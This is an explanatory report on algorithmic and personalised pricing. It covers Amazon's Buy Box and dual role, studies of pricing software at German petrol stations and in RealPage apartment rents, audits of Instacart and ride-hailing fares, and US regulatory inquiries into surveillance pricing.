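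Amazon said it would appeal. It argues that the decision misunderstands how retail competition works and could hinder innovation, according to Matussek (2026), in *Amazon Told to Drop Price Policy, Pay $70 Million in Germany*. The strongest point in Amazon's favour is that most shoppers buy whatever is in the Buy Box, so some would pay more than they needed to if Amazon had to feature an overpriced offer. The decision does allow Amazon to act against excessive prices, so the strength of this point depends largely on how far above the usual price an offer must be to count as excessive.

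Neither argument includes an estimate of how the caps affect the prices German shoppers pay. Schebitz (2026) reports in *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* that Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027. In Japan, Amazon has loosened its price rule for sellers after a review by the competition authority, according to *Amazon Japan lockert die Preisregel für Verkäufer* (Seyfferth, 2026).

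### When the marketplace is also a seller

Amazon's two roles also affect its pricing incentives. Eisfeld and colleagues identify two opposing effects. Suppose a bag of coffee costs any seller $12, the price is $20 and Amazon's commission is 15 per cent.

Amazon pays no commission on its own sales, so it can cover its costs at any price above $12, while a third-party seller needs at least $14.12. This gives Amazon a reason to charge less than an independent seller in its position would.

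But Amazon also profits from its competitors' sales. It earns $8 when it sells the coffee itself and $3 in commission when a third-party seller does. If a price increase drives a customer from Amazon to that seller, Amazon loses $5 instead of $8. This gives it a reason to charge more. In theory, then, prices could fall less when Amazon starts selling a product than when another independent shop does.

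Eisfeld and colleagues studied hundreds of episodes in which Amazon temporarily started or stopped selling a product. They used prices from January 2021 to March 2025 for eight types of product, including coffee, televisions and T-shirts. Third-party prices fell by about 6 per cent in the days after Amazon started selling a product and rose by about 5 per cent after it stopped.

These estimates assume that nothing else affecting prices changed when Amazon started or stopped selling a product. Amazon might run out of a product because demand has surged, and third-party sellers would then raise their prices anyway. To check for this, Eisfeld and colleagues look at whether prices were already moving beforehand. The effect also applies to a fairly small part of the marketplace. In each of the eight categories, Amazon and third-party sellers offered the same product in at most about 8 per cent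 of product-weeks, although the overlap was generally greater among popular products.

Amazon's commission also affects how sellers respond to rising costs. If the coffee costs $1 more, a third-party seller's break-even price rises by $1.18, because Amazon takes 15 per cent of any price increase. Amazon's own break-even price rises by only $1. Eisfeld and colleagues found that third-party prices did respond more strongly than Amazon's to changes in the cost of coffee and cocoa beans. When costs rise, third-party sellers must accept lower margins or risk losing customers to Amazon.

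Price effects over a few days don't show whether buyers benefit in the long run from Amazon both running the marketplace and selling on it. Eisfeld and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a marketplace that also sells raises its commission to push customers towards its own products, leaving fewer sellers and higher prices. In another model they cite, buyers gain because the marketplace's own offer forces a better seller to cut its price. Gleason and colleagues cite a simulation in which removing Amazon as a seller raises both third-party sellers' profits and the prices shoppers pay.

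## Petrol stations and apartment rents before and after pricing software

Most studies of online sellers begin after pricing software had spread, so they can't show earlier prices. The best-known studies of its adoption cover two offline markets, German petrol stations and American apartments, because their records go back to before the software was common. Germany has required petrol stations to report every price change since 2013, about four years before pricing software became widely available there. For American apartments, a commercial database holds yearly rents and occupancy from 2005, when the software had almost no users.

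### Finding the petrol stations that adopted software

All German petrol stations report their prices to a government unit, which passes them on to apps and car navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap petrol. The reports don't show which stations use pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred this in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* from how each station changed its prices.

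The researchers looked at how often a petrol station changes its price each day, how quickly it responds to rivals, and how strongly it reacts to the price of crude oil and to local weather, according to a 2023 summary by two of them, Clark and Ershov.

A station might change its price five times a day until early June 2017 and nine times a day afterwards. The researchers split its record at each week in turn and measure how much better two separate patterns fit the data than one. The week with the biggest improvement is the most likely break. They repeat this for the other three pricing habits. If the station also started responding faster to rivals in late June, the researchers count it as an adopter, because two breaks fall within four weeks of each other. One break isn't enough, because a new manager or competitor could easily change a single habit.

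About 20 per cent of stations passed this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software in Germany. This timing supports the method, because chance breaks would have been spread over the whole period. The method must still misclassify some stations.

### Why the brand's decision helps

Comparing stations that adopted pricing software directly with those that didn't would be misleading, because stations choose whether to adopt it. One station might buy the software because a new rival is reducing its margin, and the software would then look less profitable than it is. Another might have an ambitious manager who would have raised its margin even without the software, so the comparison would overstate the software's effect.

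Assad and colleagues therefore use the brand's decision as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a station adopts the software but has no other link to its margin. A brand can subsidise software or train staff across its network. If 60 per cent of one brand's stations adopt and only 10 per cent of another's do, a station with the first brand is more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The researchers use each brand's adoption rate to predict whether its stations adopt, then measure how margins change with predicted adoption alone.

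This fails if a brand changes something else at the same time, such as its pricing policy, because the estimated effect of the software would then include the effect of the other change. The study's December 2020 draft also uses a second instrument, the quality of local broadband, because most of this software needs a fast connection. The effects are similar but somewhat larger, which is reassuring because petrol brands don't control broadband quality.

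### Margins rise when every station adopts

The margin in this study is the pump price minus the wholesale price. According to Clark and Ershov, adopting pricing software raises the margin by about 15 per cent on average, but the increase comes from stations that have competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rise only if all of them adopt the software, and are then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none did.

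These percentages apply to the margin, which is a small part of the price. The December 2020 draft implies a margin of roughly 8.5 cents a litre, so a 15 per cent increase would add about 1.3 cents a litre, or about 65 cents on a 50-litre tank. A 40 per cent increase would add about 3.4 cents a litre, or about €1.70 a tank.

The differences between markets are the main evidence that the software affects competition. If the software only predicted demand better, stations with no rivals should profit from it too. In the 2020 draft, those stations' average margins didn't change significantly, and their highest prices fell.

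In Brown and MacKay's theory, prices rise even if only one firm can change its prices faster than its rivals, but the draft found no change in margins when only one of two competing stations adopted the software. A station without the software can still change its price within hours, so the difference in speed may have been too small to affect margins.

Once every station in a market had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. The draft also finds that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. Both findings are consistent with algorithms that had learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

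But a fixed rule that instantly matches every price cut would also explain the first finding. The year-long delay is harder to explain with such a rule, but a year is very short for basic Q-learning. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes fewer than 4,000 changes in a year, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to learn. Suppliers say their software first trains on past data, which could shorten the process.

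Researchers also don't know whether competing stations bought the same software. If they did, the supplier might be coordinating their prices, and regulators would need to respond differently than if separate programs had learned to avoid a price war. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of the software in use, but know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company. Their study provides much stronger evidence that the software weakened competition than of how it did so.

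### Older figures for petrol

Many publications still quote the first version of the study, a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues. It reported that margins rose by 9 per cent after stations adopted pricing software, and by 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted it.

| | First working paper, 2020 | December 2020 draft | Final study, as summarised in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
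| Pricing habits examined | – | 3 | 4 |
| Stations counted as adopters | – | About 30% | About 20% |
| Increase in margin on adoption | 9% | 9% | About 15% |
| Increase where all stations adopted | 28% (two stations) | 38% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

Part of the change comes from a stricter test of which stations had adopted the software. The December draft used the average size of price changes as one of three pricing habits for identifying adopters. The final study dropped that measure and added reactions to oil prices and weather.

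*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) repeats both early figures, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites the 2024 article for the 28 per cent. The abstract of that article contains no percentages, which may be why the early ones are still cited. Even Ershov gave a figure of 30 per cent for two- and three-station markets in a July 2024 talk for MSI, a marketing research institute. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than any single figure suggests. In every version, margins in small markets rise only when every station adopts the software.

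### RealPage and its customers

Owners of large American apartment buildings often hire management companies to run them and set rents. Many of these companies use software from RealPage, which recommends a rent for each type of apartment and length of lease. RealPage says the software relies mainly on a building's own demand and vacancies. It then uses anonymised rents from many sources to estimate how strongly tenants react to price. Managers can reject a recommendation, but they reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of them.

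Until 2017, RealPage's program YieldStar had about as many users as its main rival, Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage bought LRO that December. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) find that after the purchase, more than 95 per cent of users of pricing software were RealPage customers. In slides presented at an FTC conference in February 2026, they give RealPage's share as more than 80 per cent.

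RealPage says its programs cover 10.4 per cent of rented homes in American metropolitan areas, or about 4.2 million. That is about 21 per cent of homes in buildings with at least five apartments, and more than 30 per cent of those in buildings with at least 20.

These buildings have many owners, but very few companies supply their software. In Seattle, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is only 61 if each owner counts as a firm and 287 if each management company does. If all users of the same program count as one firm, the index is 2,796, well above the level that American agencies consider highly concentrated. The last figure describes competition in Seattle only if users of the same program set rents as one firm would.

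Calder-Wang and Kim used yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for 37,216 buildings, with 7.2 million apartments, in 50 metropolitan areas. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted which pricing program, and when. By 2019 the adopters included the 20 largest management companies and accounted for 34 per cent of the apartments in the data.

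### Rents that follow the market

Suppose a recession lowers the going rent for an apartment from $1,500 to $1,400. A manager who is slow to notice keeps asking for $1,500 and ends up with empty apartments, while software that adjusts quickly recommends $1,400 and keeps the building full. In a recovery, the software raises the rent sooner, while the slow manager charges too little. Calder-Wang and Kim call this quick adjustment to the market responsive pricing.

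The results fit this description. In 2009, the worst year of the recession, adopters charged about 4 per cent less than other buildings in the same city and price range. From 2015 to 2018 they charged 2 to 3 per cent more, and their occupancy was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower. Adopters also cut rents more in cities where unemployment rose more.

The evidence for 2009 is stronger for rents than for occupancy. In the main estimate, adopters' occupancy was 0.4 percentage points higher that year, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Calder-Wang and Kim also used an instrument similar to the one for petrol, based on how common the software was in the other cities where a management company worked. With this instrument, adopters' rents in 2009 were about 16 per cent lower and their occupancy was no higher. The software probably lowered rents in the recession, but it is unclear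 by how much.

Responsive pricing can raise total welfare, since fewer apartments stand empty when demand is weak. But in a recovery, a tenant whose manager would have been slow to raise the rent pays more because of the software, even if no landlords coordinate.

### Why higher rents don't prove coordination

Coordination would also raise adopters' rents and lower their occupancy, so the recovery figures fit both explanations, and only the recession figures clearly distinguish between them.

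| Adopters compared with similar buildings | Rent | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive pricing in a recession | Lower | Higher |
| Responsive pricing in a recovery | Higher | Lower |
| Coordination at any time | The same or higher | Lower |

Lower rents in 2009 show that the software did something other than coordinate rents, but it may also have coordinated them.

Calder-Wang and Kim therefore also compared adopters in different neighbourhoods of the same city. Suppose demand is rising and more of a building's neighbours install responsive software. The neighbours' rents rise faster, so some of their would-be tenants turn to the first building, which can charge more and still fill more apartments. As the software spreads, rent and occupancy should therefore move in the same direction under responsive pricing, whereas under coordination rents should rise and occupancy should fall, because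 landlords accept more empty apartments in return for higher rents.

When the share of apartments in a neighbourhood using YieldStar increased by 10 percentage points, YieldStar users charged about 0.4 per cent more rent and their occupancy fell by 0.4 percentage points. For the same increase in LRO use, LRO users' rents rose by 0.7 per cent and their occupancy fell by 0.6 points. The spread of one program had no clear effect on users of the other.

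Rising demand can't easily explain this, because it would have filled the buildings, but rising costs could. If running a building became more expensive in the neighbourhoods where the software was spreading, landlords would have charged more and let fewer apartments even without coordinating. The next test is meant to address this cost explanation.

### Testing joint profit against own profit

Suppose two buildings use the same software. Each has 90 tenants who pay $1,500 a month, and each occupied apartment costs $1,000 to supply. If the first building's rent rose by $20, four tenants would leave, and one of them would move to the second building.

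The first building would then have 86 tenants and earn $44,720 instead of $45,000. A manager who cared only about that building would leave the rent alone. But the second building would gain a tenant and $500, so the two together would earn $220 more. Software that maximised the buildings' joint profit would recommend the increase.

Researchers can't see what profit the software maximises, and they can't see landlords' costs. The conduct test gets round this in four steps:

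1. Estimate how renters choose between buildings, using rents, occupancy and household data from ten cities.
2. Calculate the markup each building would choose if it maximised its own profit, and the markup it would choose if it maximised the joint profit of everyone using the same software.
3. Subtract each markup from the actual rent. This gives two estimates of the building's cost, one for each theory.
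4. Check which set of costs is more believable.

For the last step, Calder-Wang and Kim look at how similar a building is to its rivals in age, quality and number of bedrooms. Similar rivals limit the markup a building can charge but shouldn't change what it costs to run. If the costs implied by a theory vary with the rivals' features, its markup is probably wrong.

In a hypothetical example, two similar buildings should cost the same to run. The first competes mainly with users of the same software and charges $1,540, while the second competes mainly with other landlords and charges $1,500. If the own-profit theory predicts a markup of $500 for both, it implies that the first building costs $1,040 to run and the second $1,000, with no obvious reason for the difference. If the joint-profit theory predicts markups of $540 and $500, it fits better because it implies that both buildings cost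 $1,000 to run.

From the first step, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a building that raises its rent by 1 per cent loses about 3 per cent of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raised rents by that much together, they would lose only 1.3 per cent. Joint pricing could therefore raise rents, but only to a limited extent, because 79 per cent of renters who leave a building move to housing outside the data.

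For 2009 to 2017, the test favours joint profit maximisation among YieldStar users and, separately, among LRO users. The test statistics differ slightly between the paper's text and its table, but all are between 2.2 and 2.9, above the usual threshold of 1.96. The result also holds when buildings run by the same management company count as one firm, so common management doesn't explain it. The test shows no significant sign of coordination between the two groups.

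For the period after RealPage bought LRO, the test can't distinguish full coordination among all RealPage customers from no coordination, but it favours partial coordination. RealPage says it kept LRO's database separate from that of its own pricing program, which could explain the result.

The test only shows which of two theories fits better, and both could be wrong. It also can't show why rents look as if landlords maximised joint profit. Someone may have designed the software for that purpose. But software that ignored competitors, or underestimated how readily tenants move, would also recommend rents that were too high, without anyone intending to coordinate. Calder-Wang and Kim say they can't determine from their findings whether anyone broke the law.

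### $25, $53 or $70 a month

In 2019, the joint-profit markup was on average $24.90 a month higher than the own-profit markup, or 1.4 per cent of the average rent. The difference was less than $22 in half of the local markets and more than $36 in a quarter of them.

Calder-Wang and Kim apply the average markup of $25 a month to RealPage's 4.2 million apartments and estimate a total of about $1.5 billion a year. But $25 × 12 × 4.2 million is $1.26 billion. The estimate also assumes that the markup in ten cities applies nationwide.

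Their slides, dated six days after the paper, give $53 instead of $25. According to the paper's last table, the average would be $53.10 if all RealPage customers coordinated with each other, including those who use LRO, but the test found no significant support for this hypothetical case. The $25 figure is better supported because it assumes that YieldStar users coordinate only with other YieldStar users, and LRO users only with other LRO users.

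In 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers gave a still higher estimate. It put the cost at $70 a month, or 4 per cent of the rent, for each apartment priced with RealPage's software, and at more than $100 in six large metropolitan areas.

| Estimate | Who coordinates | Extra cost per apartment per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, paper | Users of each program separately | $25 | $1.26 billion |
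| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides | All RealPage customers | $53 | $2.7 billion |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Users of each program separately | $70 | $3.8 billion |

Each total in the first two rows is the monthly cost per apartment multiplied by 4.2 million apartments. The Council's total implies about 4.5 million apartments, so it is larger mostly because its cost per apartment is higher. That cost is also much larger as a percentage of rent, so higher rents in 2023 don't explain the difference.

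The Council assumed, based on Calder-Wang and Kim's research, that landlords coordinated, and didn't test this itself. It estimated how strongly renters would respond if all users of a program raised rents together, calculated the resulting markup, and subtracted the markup landlords would charge if they set rents independently. It had only averages for whole metropolitan areas, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim used data on individual buildings and the choices of different kinds of household. The Council describes its results as a guide to the rough size of the cost.

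Both teams call their estimates a lower bound, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors' rents rise. That is true only if the estimated markup is correct. The estimates also leave out responsive pricing, which lowered adopters' rents in 2009 and raised them later. In Seattle, Calder-Wang and Kim find that the markup and responsive pricing together made adopters' rents lower in 2009 and higher in 2019.

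### Full buildings and better forecasts

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (2026) that landlords have little to gain from coordination. In the earlier example, the $20 increase was worthwhile only because one departing tenant moved to the second building. If that building had been full, the tenant would have gone elsewhere and the two buildings together would have lost $280.

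In their model, renters arrive at random, stay for an uncertain time and can't choose a building that is full. Coordination raises rents less when buildings are fuller. *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, a shorter article by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, puts average occupancy in American apartments at 94.3 per cent in February 2026. They say the gain from coordination is tiny at that level.

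This argument helps explain Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate more than it refutes it. Doane and colleagues cite a rent increase of about 1.5 per cent as the best available figure and point out that cartels typically raise prices by 10 per cent or more. But even this small increase adds up to more than a billion dollars a year. Occupancy also depends partly on the rents landlords choose. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, about 92 per cent of adopters' apartments were occupied, compared with 94 per cent of other landlords', so adopters had more room for each other's tenants than the national average suggests.

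The critics identify a real gap in the conduct test. Calder-Wang and Kim account for limited space by assuming that costs rise steeply as a building fills up, but renters in their model can still choose a full building. This could make the buildings look like closer substitutes than they are, in which case the $25 estimate would be too high.

A second argument is that software can reduce vacancies by improving landlords' forecasts. Suppose a tenant offers $1,400 a month for a year, and the landlord thinks the next applicant, a month later, is equally likely to offer $1,400 or $1,700. Letting the apartment now brings in $16,800 over the year. Waiting brings in an average of $1,550 a month for 11 months, or $17,050, so the landlord leaves it empty for a month. If software could predict the next offer, the landlord would wait only when the higher one was coming, and the apartment would stand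 empty half as often. In Froeb and colleagues' model, which extends this idea, less uncertainty leads to fuller buildings and lower rents.

Sharing data on vacancies can also lower rents in their model. A landlord who knows a rival's vacancies will cut the rent to compete for tenants when the rival has many empty apartments and raise it when the rival is full. Overall, landlords compete harder than they would if they knew only about their own building.

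If the software's main effects were better forecasts and shared data, occupancy should have risen as it spread. Calder-Wang and Kim found that adopters' occupancy fell in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program. This counts against the critics' account, though the fall could also reflect rising costs. Doane and colleagues disclose that Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. This is a reason to want independent tests of their model, though it doesn't make the model wrong.

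A third possibility is that pooled data raises rents even though every landlord maximises only its own profit. For example, if the data shows that demand is strong, all landlords may raise their rents at once. The conduct test compares only two theories, so some of what is attributed to coordination could be an effect of the pooled data.

In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate information sharing from collusion. They calculate the range of costs that could explain the observed rents under any possible sharing of information, as long as landlords don't punish each other for low rents. If no cost in that range is plausible, information sharing alone can't explain the rents. Rents that it could explain fall into what they call a "gray zone". The January 2026 draft is preliminary, and it uses the same demand estimates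 as the conduct test, so an error in those estimates would affect both.

### Changes that can test these explanations

The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. Under its terms, RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data when its software recommends rents, and it must remove features that limit rent cuts. Doane and colleagues add that the company may use only data at least 12 months old and may not model areas smaller than a state. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

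New York has gone further and banned algorithmic pricing in rental housing, which RealPage is challenging on constitutional grounds.

The settlement is the more useful test of the competing explanations because it restricts the data but leaves landlords with pricing software. If shared data had helped landlords coordinate, RealPage users' rents should fall relative to other landlords' and their occupancy should rise, especially in neighbourhoods where many buildings use the same program. If Froeb and colleagues are right, losing the data should weaken competition, raising RealPage users' relative rents and lowering their occupancy.

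New York's ban removes responsive pricing as well as any coordination, so a change in rents there wouldn't show which of the two had affected them. The change may also be small in New York City, which Calder-Wang and Kim left out of their test because rent stabilisation laws cover many of its apartments and few of its landlords had adopted the software.

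## Audits of what different customers are charged

The petrol and apartment records give one price for each station or building, so they can't show whether two customers would see different prices at the same moment. Researchers test for this with audits. They have many people or test accounts request the same item from the same seller at once, then compare the prices shown. Time, place and stock are the same for everyone, so they can't explain any price differences.

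An audit can prove that different prices exist, but a simple one can't show why. To find the cause, researchers have to vary one thing at a time. Suppose 50 accounts are identical except that half use a phone and half use a laptop. If the accounts on phones repeatedly see higher prices, the device probably affects the price. Audits also rarely show what people buy or who gains overall, because most testers stop before paying.

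### Groceries on Instacart

Instacart is an American app for ordering groceries from supermarkets. In September 2025, the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the advocacy groups Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union tested whether its users all see the same prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the results.

The researchers ran five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. In the fifth, they did this together in a conference room in Washington. The volunteers then sent in screenshots without buying anything. In all, 437 people took part, but many screenshots were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the results come from 193 of them.

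About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price, and some had five. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. Basket totals differed less, by about 7 per cent on average, partly because a shopper who got a high price for one item sometimes got a low price for another.

A box of crackers at a Safeway in Seattle had four prices.

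| Price | Share of shoppers |
|---|---|
| $3.99 | 8% |
| $4.31 | 8% |
| $4.69 | 22% |
| $4.89 | 62% |

The average price was about $4.73. Charging different prices raised the average by 18 per cent if the standard price was $3.99, or lowered it by 3 per cent if the standard price was $4.89. Instacart says that most customers see the standard price, which would make it $4.89 here, but the screenshots don't show whether this is true.

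The same problem affects the report's best-known figure, a cost of about $1,200 a year for a family of four. That is 7 per cent of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries. The $1,200 is the difference between always being charged the highest total and always being charged the lowest, not the amount that price tests add to the average family's bill.

### Random prices and personalised prices

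Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal or demographic data. Two people can see different prices at the same moment because a company is testing prices at random, as in ZipRecruiter's first experiment, or because it is personalising them.

Random and personalised prices leave different patterns in the data. When prices are random, rich and poor shoppers pay about the same on average, and someone who gets a high price in one test may get a low one in the next. When prices are personalised, some trait predicts who pays more, and the same people tend to pay more each time.

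The Instacart volunteers reported their age, race, gender and income, and those in the Target tests also reported how often they used the app. None of these factors was meaningfully linked to prices, which fits Instacart's account. But the tests averaged fewer than 40 usable participants, so they could have missed small differences. Each volunteer also signed up for only one test, so the researchers couldn't see whether the same people kept getting high prices.

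A seller can use the results of a random test to personalise prices, as ZipRecruiter did, or to set one price for everyone. Instacart said that its tests helped retailers learn what matters to shoppers, and that brands advertising on the app may use data on shoppers' behaviour to choose discounts.

Some shoppers also saw different "original" prices. Everyone at one Washington store could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out price next to it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the discount looked twice as large to some people as to others.

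On 22 December 2025, Instacart stopped letting retailers test item prices, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Instacart acknowledged that the tests had left some people questioning the prices they saw. Ending the tests doesn't by itself end personalised discounts.

### Uber and Lyft fares

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports tested 30 Uber and Lyft routes in 17 states. Volunteers checked each route within a few minutes of each other, often within the same minute. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* puts the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices at about 50 per cent. On one Lyft route in Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices.

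Discounts explain much of the gap in fares between customers on some routes. At 5:47 p.m., 18 people checked the same Uber trip near Phoenix. Their fares before discounts ranged from about $55 to $60, a gap of 9 per cent. After discounts, they ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38 per cent.

Uber and Lyft say they don't use personal data to set base fares, but they acknowledge using it for discounts. The distinction matters little to riders, because a $55 fare with a personalised discount of 20 per cent costs the same as a personalised fare of $44.

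Fares also differed when neither person had a discount. On one route in Florida, one person saw a fare of $94.96 and another saw $65.95. The companies attribute such differences to changing market conditions, such as the number of drivers nearby, and to imprecise GPS signals. Consumer Reports didn't control for the supply of drivers, traffic or expected arrival times. A few minutes can matter, since Uber updated its surge multipliers every two minutes in Castillo's Houston data. It is therefore much harder to request identical rides at the same moment than identical groceries.

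Lyft also argues that dozens of people checking one route may have raised fares by making demand look higher. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited both companies' prices, doubts that so few people could affect fares that much in the cities tested, most of which were big.

The clustering of prices is better evidence against a purely market-based explanation. On the Florida route, more than 40 people saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. If small differences in timing and location explained the gaps, fares should have been more scattered. The pattern suggests that the software starts with a common fare and changes it for some riders, but it doesn't show how the software chooses them. Consumer Reports doesn't dispute the companies' statement that base fares aren't personalised. Repeating the test with the same riders would show whether some of them consistently pay more.

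The audit also found discounts that seemed to be fake. One person on the Florida route saw a fare of $65.95 next to a crossed-out $82.08, although most others were offered $65.95 with no discount advertised. About 11 per cent of the advertised discounts were of this kind, according to Consumer Reports. Uber says that messages such as "Fares lower than usual" compare a fare with past fares and don't promise a discount.

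### Tickets and hotels

Reporters have run similar tests on other websites. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Continues Inquiry into Surveillance Pricing Practices* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, the ticket website StubHub showed different prices for the same tickets at the same time, seemingly depending on the customer's location and device and whether they had signed in. In the other, hotel booking sites showed higher prices to people in richer regions.

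These findings link price differences to particular customer traits, which the Instacart test did not. But a website that runs random price tests could show a phone user a higher price than a laptop user by chance. Auditors can rule this out only if the difference persists over many repeated comparisons.

### The data behind the prices

Audits reveal prices but not the data behind them. In July 2024 the FTC therefore ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to provide information about these products and services. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published initial staff findings that draw on documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, including supermarkets, clothing shops and online casinos.

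Pricing tools can use a customer's location, device, language settings and past purchases. Some also record how far people scroll, how much of a video they watch and what they leave in their carts. A tool can combine this with data from loyalty schemes and data brokers in a profile linked to an email address or browser cookie. The seller can then estimate, for example, how likely someone is to buy in the next month.

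Some of the tools set prices for whole groups of stores rather than individual shoppers, based on past sales and competitors' prices. Others change the order in which products appear but not their prices. In one of the FTC's hypothetical examples, a website identifies a shopper as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. Everyone would pay the same for each thermometer, so an audit of a single product would find no price difference, but the parent might still spend more.

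The companies claimed that their tools raise clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent and margins by 1 to 4 per cent. These are sales claims, and the staff hadn't yet established how the tools affect the prices people pay. Some companies also disputed that their tools set individual prices.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from the release, arguing that the staff should finish the work instead of rushing to meet a political deadline. He later closed the study as the agency's chair. In October 2026, the FTC said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the study, according to *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026). The criticism is fair with regard to prices, but the documents did show what data the tools can use.

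On 28 October, the FTC announced that it had ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. They have 45 days from receiving the orders to respond, so most answers should arrive around mid-December.

### The congressional inquiries

The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry in March 2026. In May, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, began another by writing to 25 large companies. He wrote to eight airlines in July and to ride-hailing, ticketing, travel and food delivery companies in October.

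So far, the inquiries have revealed more about companies' capabilities than about the prices they charge. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee reports in *Comer Continues Investigation into Surveillance Pricing Practices* that several of the companies the committee approached own patents on technology for tracking shoppers' behaviour. He adds that shoppers often can't tell whether their data affected a price.

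A Senate hearing on 4 August produced more detail on patents. Hedges (2026), in *Your Data, Their Profit*, counted 3,143 American patent applications related to pricing and customer data that 23 large companies filed between 2015 and 2025. About ten times as many covered collecting and analysing data as setting prices. One patent, which IBM obtained and DoorDash now owns, describes adjusting an online price according to how much the customer already knows about the product's price. A company that patents a method considers it worth protecting but may not use it.

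Hepner told the hearing that surveillance pricing was a "near-ubiquitous" part of consumer retail, particularly online (*Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*, 2026). Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, said that its scale was hard to assess from outside the industry. The audits support Hedges' more cautious view, because they have found many price differences but have rarely traced them to personal data.

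More inquiries are likely. Elizabeth Warren, who is due to chair the Senate Banking Committee, has singled out surveillance pricing as a target, according to *Surveillance Pricers, Elizabeth Warren Is Coming for You* (Potts, 2026).

### Comparing neighbourhoods

Some researchers compare average prices between neighbourhoods instead of requesting the same item from several accounts. According to Consumer Reports, one such study found that Uber and Lyft fares in Chicago were higher for trips linked to poorer and non-white neighbourhoods. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighbourhood demographics. A neighbourhood's average income does not identify who was in the car, and visitors may differ from residents.

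A gap between neighbourhoods can also arise when the software uses no personal data. Suppose every trip costs $3 plus $1.50 a mile. A two-mile trip then costs $6, or $3 a mile, while a ten-mile trip costs $18, or $1.80 a mile. If people in a poor neighbourhood take two-mile trips to the shops and people in a rich one take ten-mile trips to the airport, fares per mile will be 67 per cent higher in the poor neighbourhood, even though the same formula sets every fare.

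Demand and costs can have a similar effect, for instance if surges are more common in poorer neighbourhoods. A driver who takes someone to an area where few people request rides may have to drive back without a passenger, so may need a higher fare to accept the trip.

Residents pay more whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A ban on using personal data wouldn't lower fares that are high because drivers are scarce. To separate the effect of personal data from that of driver scarcity, researchers could compare trips of the same length at the same hour with the same number of drivers nearby. A better test would be to ask people from different neighbourhoods to request the same trip from the same corner. If those from poorer areas still saw higher fares, conditions at the pickup point couldn't explain the difference.

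Consumer Reports also mentions research that found higher Uber fares for trips to and from more expensive hotels. Here richer customers probably pay more, but the reason is just as uncertain, since guests at those hotels may travel at busier times.

### Do personalised prices favour poorer customers?

People with less money are often more sensitive to price, so a seller with good data may offer them discounts. *Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing* (Li, 2025) describes this as a main argument for personalised prices, which could let people on low incomes afford better products.

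Some evidence fits this argument. At ZipRecruiter, 63 per cent of employers had lower personalised prices, and smaller companies were more likely to be among them. The hotel sites showed higher prices in richer regions. In one draft of Castillo's Houston study, low-income riders gained the most from surge pricing, but surge fares aren't personalised. None of this evidence comes from following poorer households that paid personalised prices.

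The counterargument is that price sensitivity also depends on whether people have alternatives and time to look for them. Suppose a pharmacy pays $6 for a pack of medicine and is choosing whether to charge $10 or $12. Ten of its customers are poor and have no car, while ten are richer and compare shops.

| | Buyers at $10 | Buyers at $12 | Profit at $10 | Profit at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten poorer customers without a car | 10 | 9 | $40 | $54 |
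| Ten richer customers who compare shops | 10 | 4 | $40 | $24 |
| All customers | 20 | 13 | $80 | $78 |

The pharmacy charges $10 if it must charge everyone the same price, but if it can tell the groups apart, it raises the price to $12 for poorer customers and keeps it at $10 for richer ones.

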